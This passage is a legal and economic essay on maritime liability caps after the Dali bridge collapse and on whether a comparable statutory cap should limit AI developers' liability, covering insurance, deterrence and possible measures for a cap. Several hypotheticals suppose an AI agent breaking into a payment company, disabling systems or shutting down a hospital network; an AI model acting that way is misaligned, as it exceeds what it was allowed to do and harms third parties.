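By the summer of 2026 the parties had settled or dropped all but about ten of the original 54 claims. Most of the remaining claims were for income lost because the port had closed and the road across the harbour was gone. The companies asked Bredar to dismiss them under *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision.

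In that case, a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller during maintenance, which kept the ship out of service for two more weeks. The company that had hired the ship sued the dock for lost profits, but its claim failed because the propeller belonged to someone else. Courts have since read the decision as a general rule of maritime law that a person who negligently damages property does not owe compensation for pure economic loss to people who have no ownership or similar interest in it.

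Bredar applied the rule on 25 August and dismissed most of the remaining claims. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* lists many of the claimants who lost, including dockworkers who had no work, a shipping company whose vessels could not reach their loading berth, a sugar refiner and a yacht dealer. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, adds that some businesses had claimed for lost advertising revenue and higher shipping costs.

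The surviving claims all concern physical damage. Baltimore can still claim for a 72-inch water main under the river, but not for the wear on its other roads and bridges. The county can try to prove it has a property interest in shorelines where debris washed up. Owners of damaged cargo can also pursue their claims.

This ruling limits liability by the kind of loss, regardless of the amount. A dockworker who lost $5,000 in wages gets nothing. *Robins* does not bar the city's claim for the water main, although the companies could still ask for the cap. Maryland had also claimed lost income, in the form of tolls, but its position was much stronger than the dockworkers' because it owned the bridge that fell.

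A defendant can rely on *Robins* without proving that its managers were blameless, so the rule also protects shipowners who would lose the cap. The claimants argued, however, that the rule has exceptions for intentional or criminal conduct.

The usual defence of the rule is that liability would otherwise have no obvious stopping point. Witherington reports that about 15,000 people rely directly on the port's operations for employment and that Maryland links over 140,000 jobs to its activity. Each of their employers has suppliers and customers, who have suppliers and customers of their own. Requiring damage to the claimant's property gives courts a clear limit, but it has little to do with who suffered most. A dockworker who could not pay his rent has no claim, even though a cargo owner with one dented crate does.

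Lawmakers can choose a different boundary. The international oil funds pay fishermen and hotels for income lost to a spill, even if no oil touched their property, as long as the loss is linked closely enough to the pollution. The American Oil Pollution Act also allows claims for lost profits when oil damages natural resources that belong to someone else. If the *Dali* had closed the port by spilling oil, some of the businesses that lost in August might have had a claim.

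### AI systems that cause financial losses

*Robins* sets a rule of maritime law, so it would not directly apply to most harm from AI systems. On land, each American state has its own rules on pure economic loss, and most lead to similar results. Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, whose Supreme Court refused in 2019 to let businesses near a large gas leak sue for lost earnings if they had suffered no injury or property damage. Some states make exceptions. In 1985 New Jersey's highest court let an airline sue over business it lost when a chemical leak at a nearby rail yard forced it to evacuate.

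Suppose an AI agent breaks into a payment company and disables its systems for two days, and a court finds the agent's developer negligent. The payment company spends $20 million on repairs, and shops that cannot take card payments lose $480 million in profits. Under a rule like *Robins*, the developer owes at most $20 million and the shops receive nothing. If the law instead capped liability at $100 million and allowed every kind of claim, each claimant would recover 20% of its loss. The payment company would receive $4 million and the shops $96 million.

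Even the $20 million is uncertain, because American courts have disagreed on whether corrupted data or disabled software counts as physical damage to property. If it does not, the payment company may have no negligence claim either, although it could sue under any contract it had with the developer. Exceptions for intentional wrongs might help against a person who told the agent to break in, but they would help less against a developer that was only careless.

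A rule against recovering pure economic loss does not affect claims for death or property damage. It would not bar a family's claim if an agent shut down a hospital's emergency room and a patient died, or a homeowner's claim if an AI system mismanaged the power supply and the house burned down.

A developer may owe strangers very little for a bank failure or a long payment outage, even without a cap. A cap would mainly reduce what it owes for deaths, injuries and damaged property. If lawmakers wanted developers to pay for large financial losses, they would have to create that liability, as they did for oil spills, before the size of a cap on it mattered.

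## The arguments for a cap, tested on shipping and on AI

A cap leaves victims to bear part of a loss that someone else caused, and its defenders rarely claim that this is fair. The English judge Lord Denning gave the best-known statement of their position in *The Bramley Moore*, a 1960s case about a tug. According to *Limitation of Liability as a Risk Allocation Mechanism in Maritime Law* (MacKenzie 2015), Denning agreed that the rule left little room for justice and called it a rule of public policy with "its origin in history and its justification in convenience". He also thought its principle was that a wrongdoer should pay no more than the value of his ship, but Parliament had stopped tying the cap to the ship's value in 1862.

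The cap therefore needs another justification. Its defenders say it attracts investment, matches the protection foreign rivals have, spares owners from ruin over events they cannot control, makes the risk insurable and gets money to victims faster.

### Whether ships are different

In 1992 another English judge, Lord Mustill, asked in *Ships Are Different – Or Are They?* why shipowners should have a protection that other businesses lack. He pointed out that a motorist who looks away for a moment, or a surgeon whose hand slips, can owe a fortune, and no statute limits the amount. He said the same of nuclear explosions, but the United States and other countries do cap what nuclear operators owe.

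Mustill also grouped the people a cap affects by how they came to be at risk. In what he called closed situations, everyone has agreed to share the risk, as a merchant and a shipowner do in a contract of carriage. Partly closed situations involve people who make such contracts from time to time. In open situations, the victims never chose the risk. *In the Wake of the Montreal Convention* (Smith 2015) gives Mustill's example of an aircraft that crashes into a residential area. The people on the ground gain nothing from a cap on what the airline owes.

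The barrister David Steel answered Mustill in *Ships Are Different* (1995). He acknowledged that critics saw the cap as old-fashioned and unnecessary, but defended it mainly on the grounds of insurance and certainty. Gauci reviewed the arguments on both sides the same year in *Limitation of liability in maritime law* and found no justification for the cap. More recently, Tzima and Morgan argued in *Justifying Global Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims* that the cap is still useful and that unlimited liability would harm both shipping and society.

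Gaskell takes a middle position. He accepts caps on property claims, which are often disputes between two insurers, but has long doubted that they should apply to deaths and injuries. If 5,000 people died on a cruise ship, its owner could ask for a liability cap that would not be available to the owner of a hotel on land where as many people died. Smith describes a 2002 case in which an inflatable boat run by Yachting New Zealand hit an American windsurfer off Greece and left her paralysed. She claimed NZ$15 million, but the boat was so small that the per-ton cap came to less than NZ$400,000.

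MacKenzie, a New Zealand judge, doubted that anyone designing liability rules from scratch would adopt the present system. He expected it to last anyway, because the industry has arranged its insurance around the cap and because ships need similar rules in every port. These reasons for keeping an existing cap do not support creating a new one for AI.

Mustill's categories make an AI cap harder to justify. A developer and its business customers are in a closed situation, where contracts can already limit liability, so a statutory cap would mostly affect strangers. Defenders could reply that strangers benefit too, because lower costs for developers mean cheaper AI. Carey (2024) similarly argues in *Pushing the limits* that higher premiums for shipowners would raise the price of carrying goods, and consumers would end up paying. But if everyone benefits from a cheap service, it seems fairer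 for everyone to pay a little more for it than for a few victims to go without compensation.

### Investment

The investment argument in its original form appears in the preamble to the Act of 1734, which says that merchants were "greatly discouraged from adventuring their fortunes" as owners of ships. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court still traced the cap to the need to encourage investment in maritime trade (Hamblen, 2025, *MSC Mediterranean Shipping Company SA v Conti 11 Container Schiffahrts-GmbH*).

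The argument was reasonable in 1734, though the evidence for it came largely from shipowners who wanted the protection. Someone who bought a share in a ship could lose everything they owned because of a thief on board. Company law later removed most of that danger by normally limiting a shareholder's loss to the price of the shares. Shipowners can go further by putting each ship in a separate company. Smith reports that in 2012 about 40% of world shipping involved one-ship companies registered in Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands.

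Company law has protected investors in AI companies from the start, and the companies do not obviously lack capital. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025 without any statutory cap on its liability. Anthropic, another developer, agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

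Liability uses up some of the money that investors provide. CSIS adds that Anthropic was reportedly considering using investors' funds for future settlements. A cap would leave more for research and computing, but so would a government grant, which would spread the cost over all taxpayers. Smith objects to the shipping cap because he thinks that if an industry needs a subsidy, the state should pay it, not the people the industry injures.

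### Foreign competition

Shipowners have long compared their position with that of foreign rivals. Gaskell describes eighteenth-century English legislation as partly a trade protection measure, in response to French law. The same concern about foreign competition now makes the cap hard to remove. Allen (2000), in *Limitation of Liability*, writes that no nation wants to be the first to expose its shipowners to unlimited liability, or to attract claimants from all over the world to its courts.

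Gaskell notes that the United States, China, Panama and Italy have stayed outside the main Convention without any collapse in insurance. This shows that countries can depart from the common rules, but not that they could manage without a cap, because all four have caps in their own laws.

Even if Allen is right, his argument shows only that it is risky for one country to drop the cap alone. Countries can drop a cap together, as they did for airlines in the Montreal Convention of 1999, which removed the overall limit on what an airline owes for a passenger's death or injury. The airline is strictly liable up to a fixed sum per passenger, and it owes any damages above that sum unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

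The premise that foreign rivals already have a cap seems to be false for AI. The European Union is making it easier to claim compensation for defective software. China has announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses cheaper and more widely available, according to CSIS, but these help companies pay claims and do not limit what victims can claim. Matching China's policy would therefore mean supporting insurance rather than capping liability.

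Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that a 2025 California law limits the penalty a company pays for breaking it to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. This is not a cap on liability, because it doesn't limit the damages the company owes to victims.

If one large country capped liability for AI, developers elsewhere would probably ask for the same, and each government would then find its cap hard to remove. Judging by shipping, the first cap could last a very long time.

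### Control over ships and AI systems

An eighteenth-century owner might hear nothing of a ship for months, and it seemed unjust that an event he did not know about could ruin him. MacKenzie thinks this argument needs reconsidering, because a modern owner can contact a ship at any hour, anywhere in the world.

The argument from lack of control was open to question even in 1734. The owner, unlike the merchant, had chosen the crew, which is one of the usual reasons for vicarious liability. Lack of control might explain why an owner is not to blame, but not why the merchant should bear the loss.

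Some AI companies have much more control over their models than others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record what the model does, block some uses and switch it off. That is at least as much control as a modern shipowner has, although no one can watch millions of conversations and tasks as they happen. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, loses nearly all of this control, because anyone can copy and alter the model and the developer cannot recall it.

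This second developer more closely resembles the shipowner of 1734. But it chose to give up control, whereas a shipowner of that time had no choice. Its best chance to prevent harm is before release, when it decides what to test and whether to publish. A cap would give it less financial reason to take care then.

Carey concludes that when a ship navigates by AI, the maritime conventions let the shipowner, but not the developer of the AI system, limit liability. She argues that companies operating such ships from control rooms on land should have the cap, partly so that claimants can be sure there is insurance. Gaskell is wary of extending the cap to software suppliers. He finds it hard to distinguish them from shipbuilders, who have no cap, and warns that doing so would pass the risk of AI failures on to other people who use the sea.

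### How a cap affects precautions

The main objection to any cap is that it makes carelessness cheaper. Suppose an AI company can spend $20 million a year on a precaution that halves the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution cuts the expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million. That $50 million reduction exceeds the $20 million cost, so the company should take the precaution.

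Whether it will do so depends on how much of the $10 billion it would have to pay. If it is liable whenever the accident happens, cares only about money and has no insurance, its own saving is 0.5% of the most it can lose. The most it can lose is the smallest of the harm, the company's worth and any cap.

| Company's worth | Cap | Most it can lose | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does it spend $20 million? |
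|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | None | $3 billion | $15 million | No |
| $3 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $2.5 million | No |
| $15 billion | None | $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| $15 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $2.5 million | No |

The cap changes only the richer company's decision. Bankruptcy already limits the poorer company's loss to $3 billion, whatever a court awards. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages it would owe. The threat of damages therefore does not fully deter it. Under a cap, a company that could pay those damages has the same weak incentive to avoid them.

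The precaution is worth more than $20 million only to a company that stands to lose more than $4 billion, since 0.5% of $4 billion is $20 million. A cap of $5 billion would therefore leave both companies' decisions unchanged, though the richer company's victims would recover only half of their losses. The $500 million cap does not change how careful the poorer company is, but its victims share $500 million instead of $3 billion.

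The leading AI developers are worth far more than $15 billion, but the same problem arises for larger harms. If every figure in the example were 100 times bigger, a company worth $300 billion would refuse a $2 billion precaution against a $1 trillion accident. Removing a cap would not solve this, because no company can pay more than it has.

Real companies have other reasons to be careful. They can lose customers, and their managers may face prosecution or not want to hurt anyone. Shipowners also risk their own property, because an accident that harms other people often damages or sinks the ship. An AI developer usually has less of its own property at risk, since its model would still work after its agent disabled a payment network.

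Smith reports that the English judge Lord Donaldson did not expect unlimited liability to make shipowners safer. He thought pressure from others in the industry would work better, for example if insurers covered only ships that met minimum standards. Smith replies that insurers would have more reason to insist on such standards if they stood to pay more.

### P&I clubs and the insurability argument

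The modern case for the shipping cap rests mostly on insurance, which usually comes from P&I clubs. A club's members pay contributions, known as calls, which the club increases after heavy claims. The largest clubs belong to the International Group, whose members share the biggest claims and jointly buy reinsurance, under which other insurers pay part of very large losses.

A ship can hardly trade without this cover. CSIS points out that nearly all major oil ports require it. In 2012 the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their access to P&I insurance.

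By the 1970s, according to Gaskell, negotiators generally agreed that the cap should be the highest amount that owners could insure at a reasonable cost. Carey warns that without a cap, insurance might be unobtainable, and an owner would then risk ruin on every voyage. Steel likewise expected insurers to refuse cover or charge too much, and more owners to go uninsured or use one-ship companies to shield their other assets.

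However, an insurer can limit its own risk without a legal cap. A car insurance policy may pay up to $1 million while the driver remains liable for the rest. Gaskell suggests that the clubs might write similar limits into their policies if many countries abandoned the cap. A legal cap also protects the insured company's own assets against claims above its insurance coverage, which is valuable to the company, but the risk can be insurable without that protection.

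There is also evidence that shipping's caps are lower than they need to be. The P&I clubs expect to pay more than forty times the Convention's property limit for the *Dali*. The limits for small ships may be especially low. Gaskell describes a voluntary agreement under which owners of small tankers and their insurers contribute up to 20 million SDR per spill, more than four times what the oil pollution convention requires for a 5,000-ton tanker. They probably would not have offered this if such cover were unaffordable.

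Smith points to airlines, which buy insurance even though they have no overall limit on passenger claims, and says their liability premiums are only about 0.15% of revenue. But that figure comes from a 1994 article, five years before the Montreal Convention, so it doesn't measure the cost of unlimited liability. An airline's insurer can also count the seats on a plane, whereas a ship full of chemicals has no such obvious maximum. Gaskell, who knows the clubs well, does not think they are exaggerating the cost of very large claims, although he believes others should keep testing what they say.

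### Insurers' retreat from AI in 2026

The argument that liability is hard to insure is stronger for AI companies than for shipowners. Most existing business policies do not mention AI and probably cover it. But insurers have been changing this since January 2026, when Verisk, which writes policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, made new standard AI exclusions available.

The broadest of these forms excludes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). It defines generative AI as any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition would probably include most AI agents.

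Insurers have to file such exclusions with state regulators. CSIS reports that more than 60 did so in 2026, and that regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no product from a state-licensed insurer to replace the lost cover. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) warned that any business using generative AI in its work might have a gap in its cover that it did not know about.

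Some insurers still cover AI. A lawyer who advises the industry told Insurance Journal (2026) that some may see an opportunity to charge an extra premium for the risk. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are adding express cover for AI. Specialist insurers sell AI policies too, but CSIS found that these pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

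The exclusions in general business policies mainly affect deployers, such as a builder or a clinic that uses an AI tool. For the leading developers, the problem is that their possible liabilities are much larger than any cover they can buy. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, which would pay for about 3% of the losses from the $10 billion accident in the example above.

A cap would remove only one of the obstacles to insuring AI. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, which found that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of insurability. The largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers cannot see what their customers do with AI. A cap would address the size of the loss, but it would not give insurers data on accidents or on how carefully a clinic supervises its chatbot.

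A cap might not even solve the first problem. If thousands of businesses use the same model and it fails, they may all claim on their insurance in the same week. A $500 million cap on what the developer owes would not limit what those businesses' insurers have to pay. A cap for each business would help little, since 10,000 claims of $1 million each would total $10 billion.

Insurability is still the strongest of the five premises when applied to AI, because cover is scarce. But a cap low enough to match the cover now available would leave victims of a major accident with almost nothing. Better information about risks might increase that cover without reducing victims' compensation. CSIS itself proposes independent inspections, a national database of AI incidents, and government support for catastrophic losses.

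### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Insurance could also change the outcome of the deterrence example. Suppose the law requires the $3 billion company to buy cover for the full $10 billion, and an insurer is willing to sell it. The precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $50 million a year. If the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution, it can reduce the premium by a similar amount, which gives the company good reason to spend the $20 million.

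If the insurer cannot tell whether the company has taken the precaution, the premium is the same either way. The company then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, since the insurer would pay for the accident. Because of this effect, called moral hazard, it matters a great deal whether insurers can judge how safe an AI company is.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers could regulate well under the right conditions. They can inspect a customer, set a premium for its particular risk, pay for safety research and refuse to cover companies that fall short. Trout expects insurers to be most useful for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because the customers would not punish the company by leaving. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in this conclusion, but does not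 claim that the ordinary market will produce this result. The paper proposes that the law require cover in a way that encourages a few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together.

Schwarcz and Wolff are much more doubtful, and their evidence comes from insurance against hacking. After more than twenty years, insurers in that market still struggle to tell careful customers from careless ones. They rely largely on questionnaires, partly because a customer who dislikes a thorough inspection can go to a competitor. Most premiums depend on a company's revenue or industry, so better security earns little or no discount. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

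Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers sometimes helped customers avoid lawsuits instead of attacks. Insurers brought in lawyers early after a breach to keep information about it out of court. Those lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, although insurers needed that information to learn what worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI, except where accidents are frequent and visible, as with self-driving cars. They would prefer laws that require companies to report incidents.

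Neither side expects ordinary competing insurers to make advanced AI safe, so the main question is whether a specialised insurer would do better. It could afford to hire engineers, and developers could not switch to a competitor that asked fewer questions. P&I clubs, in which shipowners insure one another, are an encouraging example, but they can spread a loss over many ships and learn from a long record of accidents. If five AI developers formed a club and one of them caused a $10 billion accident, an equal split would cost each of them $2 billion. That would give them a strong reason to check one another's work, but it might also bankrupt the smaller members.

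Liability can also encourage safety without help from insurers. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned about gaps in current law, has argued for greater liability because a developer that expects to pay for a catastrophe has its own reason to prevent one. On this view, compulsory insurance helps mainly by ensuring that there is money to pay claims. The failures that Schwarcz and Wolff describe therefore count less against this argument, at least for companies rich enough to pay.

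A low cap would undermine both Trout's proposal and Weil's. With a $500 million cap, the precaution in the example saves the insurer only $2.5 million a year, whether or not the insurer can see what the company is doing. The insurer would have little reason to demand a $20 million precaution, or to pay engineers to check that the company had taken it.

### One fund for all the victims

The last argument for a cap is that it also helps victims. MacKenzie explains that outside shipping, slower claimants may find nothing left, whereas in shipping a single court divides a limitation fund among all the claimants. Steel argued that victims are better off with a smaller sum they are certain to receive than with a larger claim against a company that may be insolvent. Gaskell agrees that limits can make settlement easier and reduce legal costs, at least for property claims between rival insurers.

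Smith replies that a court can gather all the claims in one place without limiting the total. Bankruptcy courts already do something similar when a company cannot pay everyone. He also cites the view that limits on airlines' liability were the largest cause of litigation after air crashes, because passengers who could not recover enough from the airline sued others, such as the manufacturer. If the law capped only an AI developer's liability, victims of an accident could likewise sue the deployer, the cloud provider or the user.

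How quickly a fund pays also depends on how easily claimants can break the cap. The *Dali* claimants waited more than two years for a trial on whether they could break it. An almost unbreakable cap like the Convention's avoids much of this delay, but it also denies most victims the chance of full compensation.

A cap also does not guarantee that there will be a fund, because it gives the owner a right to limit its liability without obliging it to put up any money. When the *Storstad* sank the liner *Empress of Ireland* in 1914, the victims claimed more than 3 million Canadian dollars. Gaskell explains that the *Storstad*'s owners never set up a limitation fund. They let the court sell the ship for less than half the cap. The owners had no other property within the court's reach, so the claimants had only the sale proceeds to share.

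Modern conventions deal with this, imperfectly, by requiring insurance for some kinds of accident. Gaskell cites a review of 147 incidents handled by the international oil funds up to 2018, in which 44 of the ships had no insurer or none that the reviewers could identify. The victims of those spills could still claim from the funds, which the oil industry pays for. An AI developer's victims would have no such fund, so a cap would make their compensation more certain only if the law also required someone to set the money aside.

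## What could take the place of the ton for AI systems

A per-ton cap is calculated from a ship's tonnage, but an AI developer has no ship to measure. Parliament faced a similar problem in 1900, when it capped harbour authorities' liability for damage to ships in their waters.

### A harbour's borrowed tonnage

A harbour has no tonnage, so section 2 of the *Merchant Shipping (Liability of Shipowners and others) Act 1900* based the liability cap on the tonnage of the largest British ship to have used the harbour in the previous five years. The rate of £8 per ton and the fault condition were the same as for shipowners. The ship's register was sufficient proof of its tonnage.

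If the largest ship to use a harbour in those five years was 10,000 tons, and a careless harbour employee sinks a 500-ton coaster, the authority's liability is capped at £80,000. If the coaster's crew had carelessly sunk another vessel, the cap for the coaster's owner would have been £4,000. The harbour's cap depends on the largest ship that used it, not on the authority's wealth or the size of the ship that was sunk.

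The Act did not count ships that had only been built or fitted out in the area, had sheltered there or passed through on a longer voyage, or had called with mail or passengers. Without the last exclusion, one call by a mail liner could have raised a small port's cap for five years.

An AI law could likewise base the cap on what an AI system might damage. A developer's cap could depend, for example, on the size of the largest customer that had let the developer's model operate computer systems in the previous five years. A developer whose model operated systems for a national payment network would then have a much higher cap than one whose model only drafted letters for small firms.

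A harbour can damage only the ships that come to it, but an AI agent can break into the network of a company that has never dealt with the agent's developer. There is also no public register of which businesses have connected an AI model to which systems.

### What a unit has to do

Lawmakers liked the ton because it fixed the cap before any accident, appeared in a public register and was hard to manipulate. California included similar criteria in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions of the developers and models it covers. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will apply, how simple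 that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it.

SB 53 uses these definitions to decide which companies have to follow its rules, so a slightly wrong threshold misclassifies only the companies close to it. A liability cap needs a measure that is accurate across its whole range, because the measure determines how much every victim can recover. Ideally the measure would rise with both the harm a developer could do and the amount the developer could pay, though tonnage doesn't track either very well for shipowners.

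| Unit | Known before the accident | Outsiders can check it | Hard to manipulate | Follows capacity to harm | Follows ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's tonnage | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Roughly for cargo, poorly for collisions | Weakly |
| Training compute | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Training cost | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Weakly | Partly |
| Revenue | Yes, for the previous year | If the company publishes accounts | Partly | Weakly | Partly |
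| Users or tasks | Roughly | Rarely | No | For common, small harms | Weakly |
| Available insurance | Until the policy ends | Rarely | No | No | For the insured part |
| Flat sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Training compute and training cost

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. It is the unit most like tonnage, because it measures the size of the thing itself. Regulators already use it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

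A developer plans its training runs, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own figure. The report that SB 53 requires with each new model must give the release date, languages and intended uses, but need not state the compute.

The bigger problem is that the danger from a given amount of compute is not fixed. If the cap were $10 million for every 10²⁴ operations, the developer of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have a limit of $1 billion. If better training methods later produced a model just as good at hacking with a tenth of the compute, its developer's limit would be $100 million, although the model could do the same damage. Inflation eroded the per-ton limits slowly, but progress in training methods could erode this one within a few years. California's legislature anticipated something similar when it wrote in SB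 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

Open weights make it unclear whose compute to count. A small company could download a large model's weights and adapt them for hacking with very little compute of its own. If the law counted only that compute, the company's cap would be close to zero. If the law also counted the compute from the original training run, the company would have about the same cap as the much larger developer that trained the model, and could not pay nearly that much.

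The liability of a model's original developer is also legally unsettled. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives wrong health information, the firm's liability is relatively clear, but the developer's is not. A cap based on the developer's compute could at least be calculated in this case, while one based on its revenue from the model might be zero.

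Lawmakers have also considered using the cost of training. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, capped penalties at 10% of compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Training cost is already an amount of money, so a cap based on it would not need a rate per operation. However, a developer that gets a discount from a cloud company, perhaps because the cloud company is also an investor, would have a lower cap than a rival that trained an identical model at full price. A law could avoid this by using average market prices.

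A cap based on training cost could not so easily avoid the problem of cheap models. If a company spends $5 million training a hacking agent that does $200 million of damage, a cap of 10% of training cost is $500,000, or 0.25% of the loss. The same problem arose with Gibson's tug, and an AI law could address it by setting a minimum limit, as modern shipping law does for small ships.

### Revenue, users, insurance and a flat sum

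Revenue is a better measure of what a company can pay, and a listed company has to publish it. But it depends on accounting choices. An unsigned *Private Company Research Note* on Anthropic reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $19 billion in March 2026 to about $30 billion in April. It says one likely reason is that the later figure included the full price of sales through cloud marketplaces. Such an accounting change would raise a revenue-based cap even if the company's models did nothing different.

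Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A developer that gives away a powerful model may earn nothing from it, while a company that makes most of its money from advertising would have a very high cap even for a modest AI product. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers use revenue only because they lack a better measure.

The number of users looks more promising because the modern limit for ferries similarly depends on how many passengers a ship may carry. Kierans and colleagues note that the AI Act presumes a model to have significant market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. More users probably mean more victims of everyday harms such as bad medical advice.

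But a ferry's passengers are the people most likely to drown if it sinks, whereas the victims of an AI system may never have used it. One customer with one agent could shut down a hospital's network. Nobody knows how many people use an open-weights model. Counting tasks instead of users would not help much, since a task can be a single email or a week of programming, and a developer could choose the definition that gave the lowest count.

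If a developer's liability cap equalled the insurance cover it had bought, the developer could lower the cap by buying less. If the cap equalled the most that insurers were willing to sell, someone would have to establish that amount every year, and victims would receive less if insurers were cautious. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

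Insurance cover is also a poor measure of what a rich company can afford, because a developer can evidently accept and pay liabilities larger than its cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement and that the company has promised to compensate customers with no upper limit.

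A flat sum per event avoids all these difficulties of measurement, and nobody can manipulate it. But it takes no account of a developer's size or of what its model does. The largest AI companies could easily pay a cap of $500 million, while a start-up worth $20 million would go bankrupt long before its liability reached that sum. The cap would also be the same for a model that writes poems as for one that runs a power grid.

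Lawmakers could instead try to measure danger directly, by testing what a model can do. The AI Act already lets the European Commission classify a model by its capabilities as well as its compute. But Kierans and colleagues point out that the companies themselves, or evaluators they hire, largely check the safety of these models. If a worse test result raised a developer's cap, the developer would have a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

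### Why a limit on fines is not a cap on damages

Several AI laws already contain maximum amounts, but these limit fines. Under European Commission's *Article 101*, the section of the AI Act on general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that this power took effect on 2 August 2026. *Chapter XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out a maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover for anyone who uses AI in a way the Act prohibits outright.

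SB 53 caps penalties at a flat $1 million per violation, which lawmakers reduced from $10 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. They apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that train models above the compute threshold and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about risk, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety rules.

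Schwarcz and Wolff's description of this maximum as a limit for a major incident is misleading, because a company that commits several violations can owe $1 million for each, and because the law sets no penalty for the incident itself. Suppose an AI agent does $2 billion of damage and its developer reports this a month after discovering it, when the law allows 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for the late report. The victims can sue the developer for the $2 billion whether or not the report was late, because SB 53 expressly leaves existing rights and remedies in place.

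A fine needs a ceiling because there is no obvious amount to charge for an offense such as failing to publish a safety document. Lawmakers have to choose a scale, and basing it on turnover makes the fine matter to large companies as well as small ones. Damages are already measured by the victim's loss. A ceiling on damages reduces what the people harmed by a company can recover, whereas a ceiling on fines limits how far the state can punish it.

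### Three caps for Anthropic

Laws on fines at least offer some rates to try. The cap for an AI developer could be 3% of its revenue, the rate in the AI Act, or 10% of its computing costs, the rate in SB 1047. Another possible cap is $50 million, the most that the specialist AI insurance policies found by CSIS would pay for one customer.

The unsigned research note puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its training costs for all models that year at $4.1 billion. Both figures are rough because they are second-hand. Sacra, which tracks private companies' finances, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026 at $9.863 billion and its revenue at about $17 billion, or 1.72 times that expense. The table multiplies these quarterly figures by four.

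| Basis for the cap | Amount | Cap | Share of a $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $135 million | 1.4% |
| 3% of revenue, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $67.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 20% |
| 10% of training costs, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $410 million | 4.1% |
| 10% of compute and infrastructure costs, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $39.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 39% |
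| Largest specialist AI policy | $50 million | $50 million | 0.5% |

The highest of these caps is almost eighty times the lowest. For a company growing this fast, the cap also depends heavily on when revenue is measured. A law that used the previous year's revenue, as the AI Act does for fines, would have capped Anthropic's liability at $135 million throughout 2026, although by the third quarter its revenue was running at about fifteen times the 2025 level.

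The two rows on computing costs are not fully comparable, because the 2026 figure includes the cost of serving customers as well as training. The 2026 figure also reflects the price of compute. According to Sacra, Anthropic's margins fell in that quarter mainly because of $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. A cap based on cost goes up when chips become more expensive, even if the models are no more dangerous.

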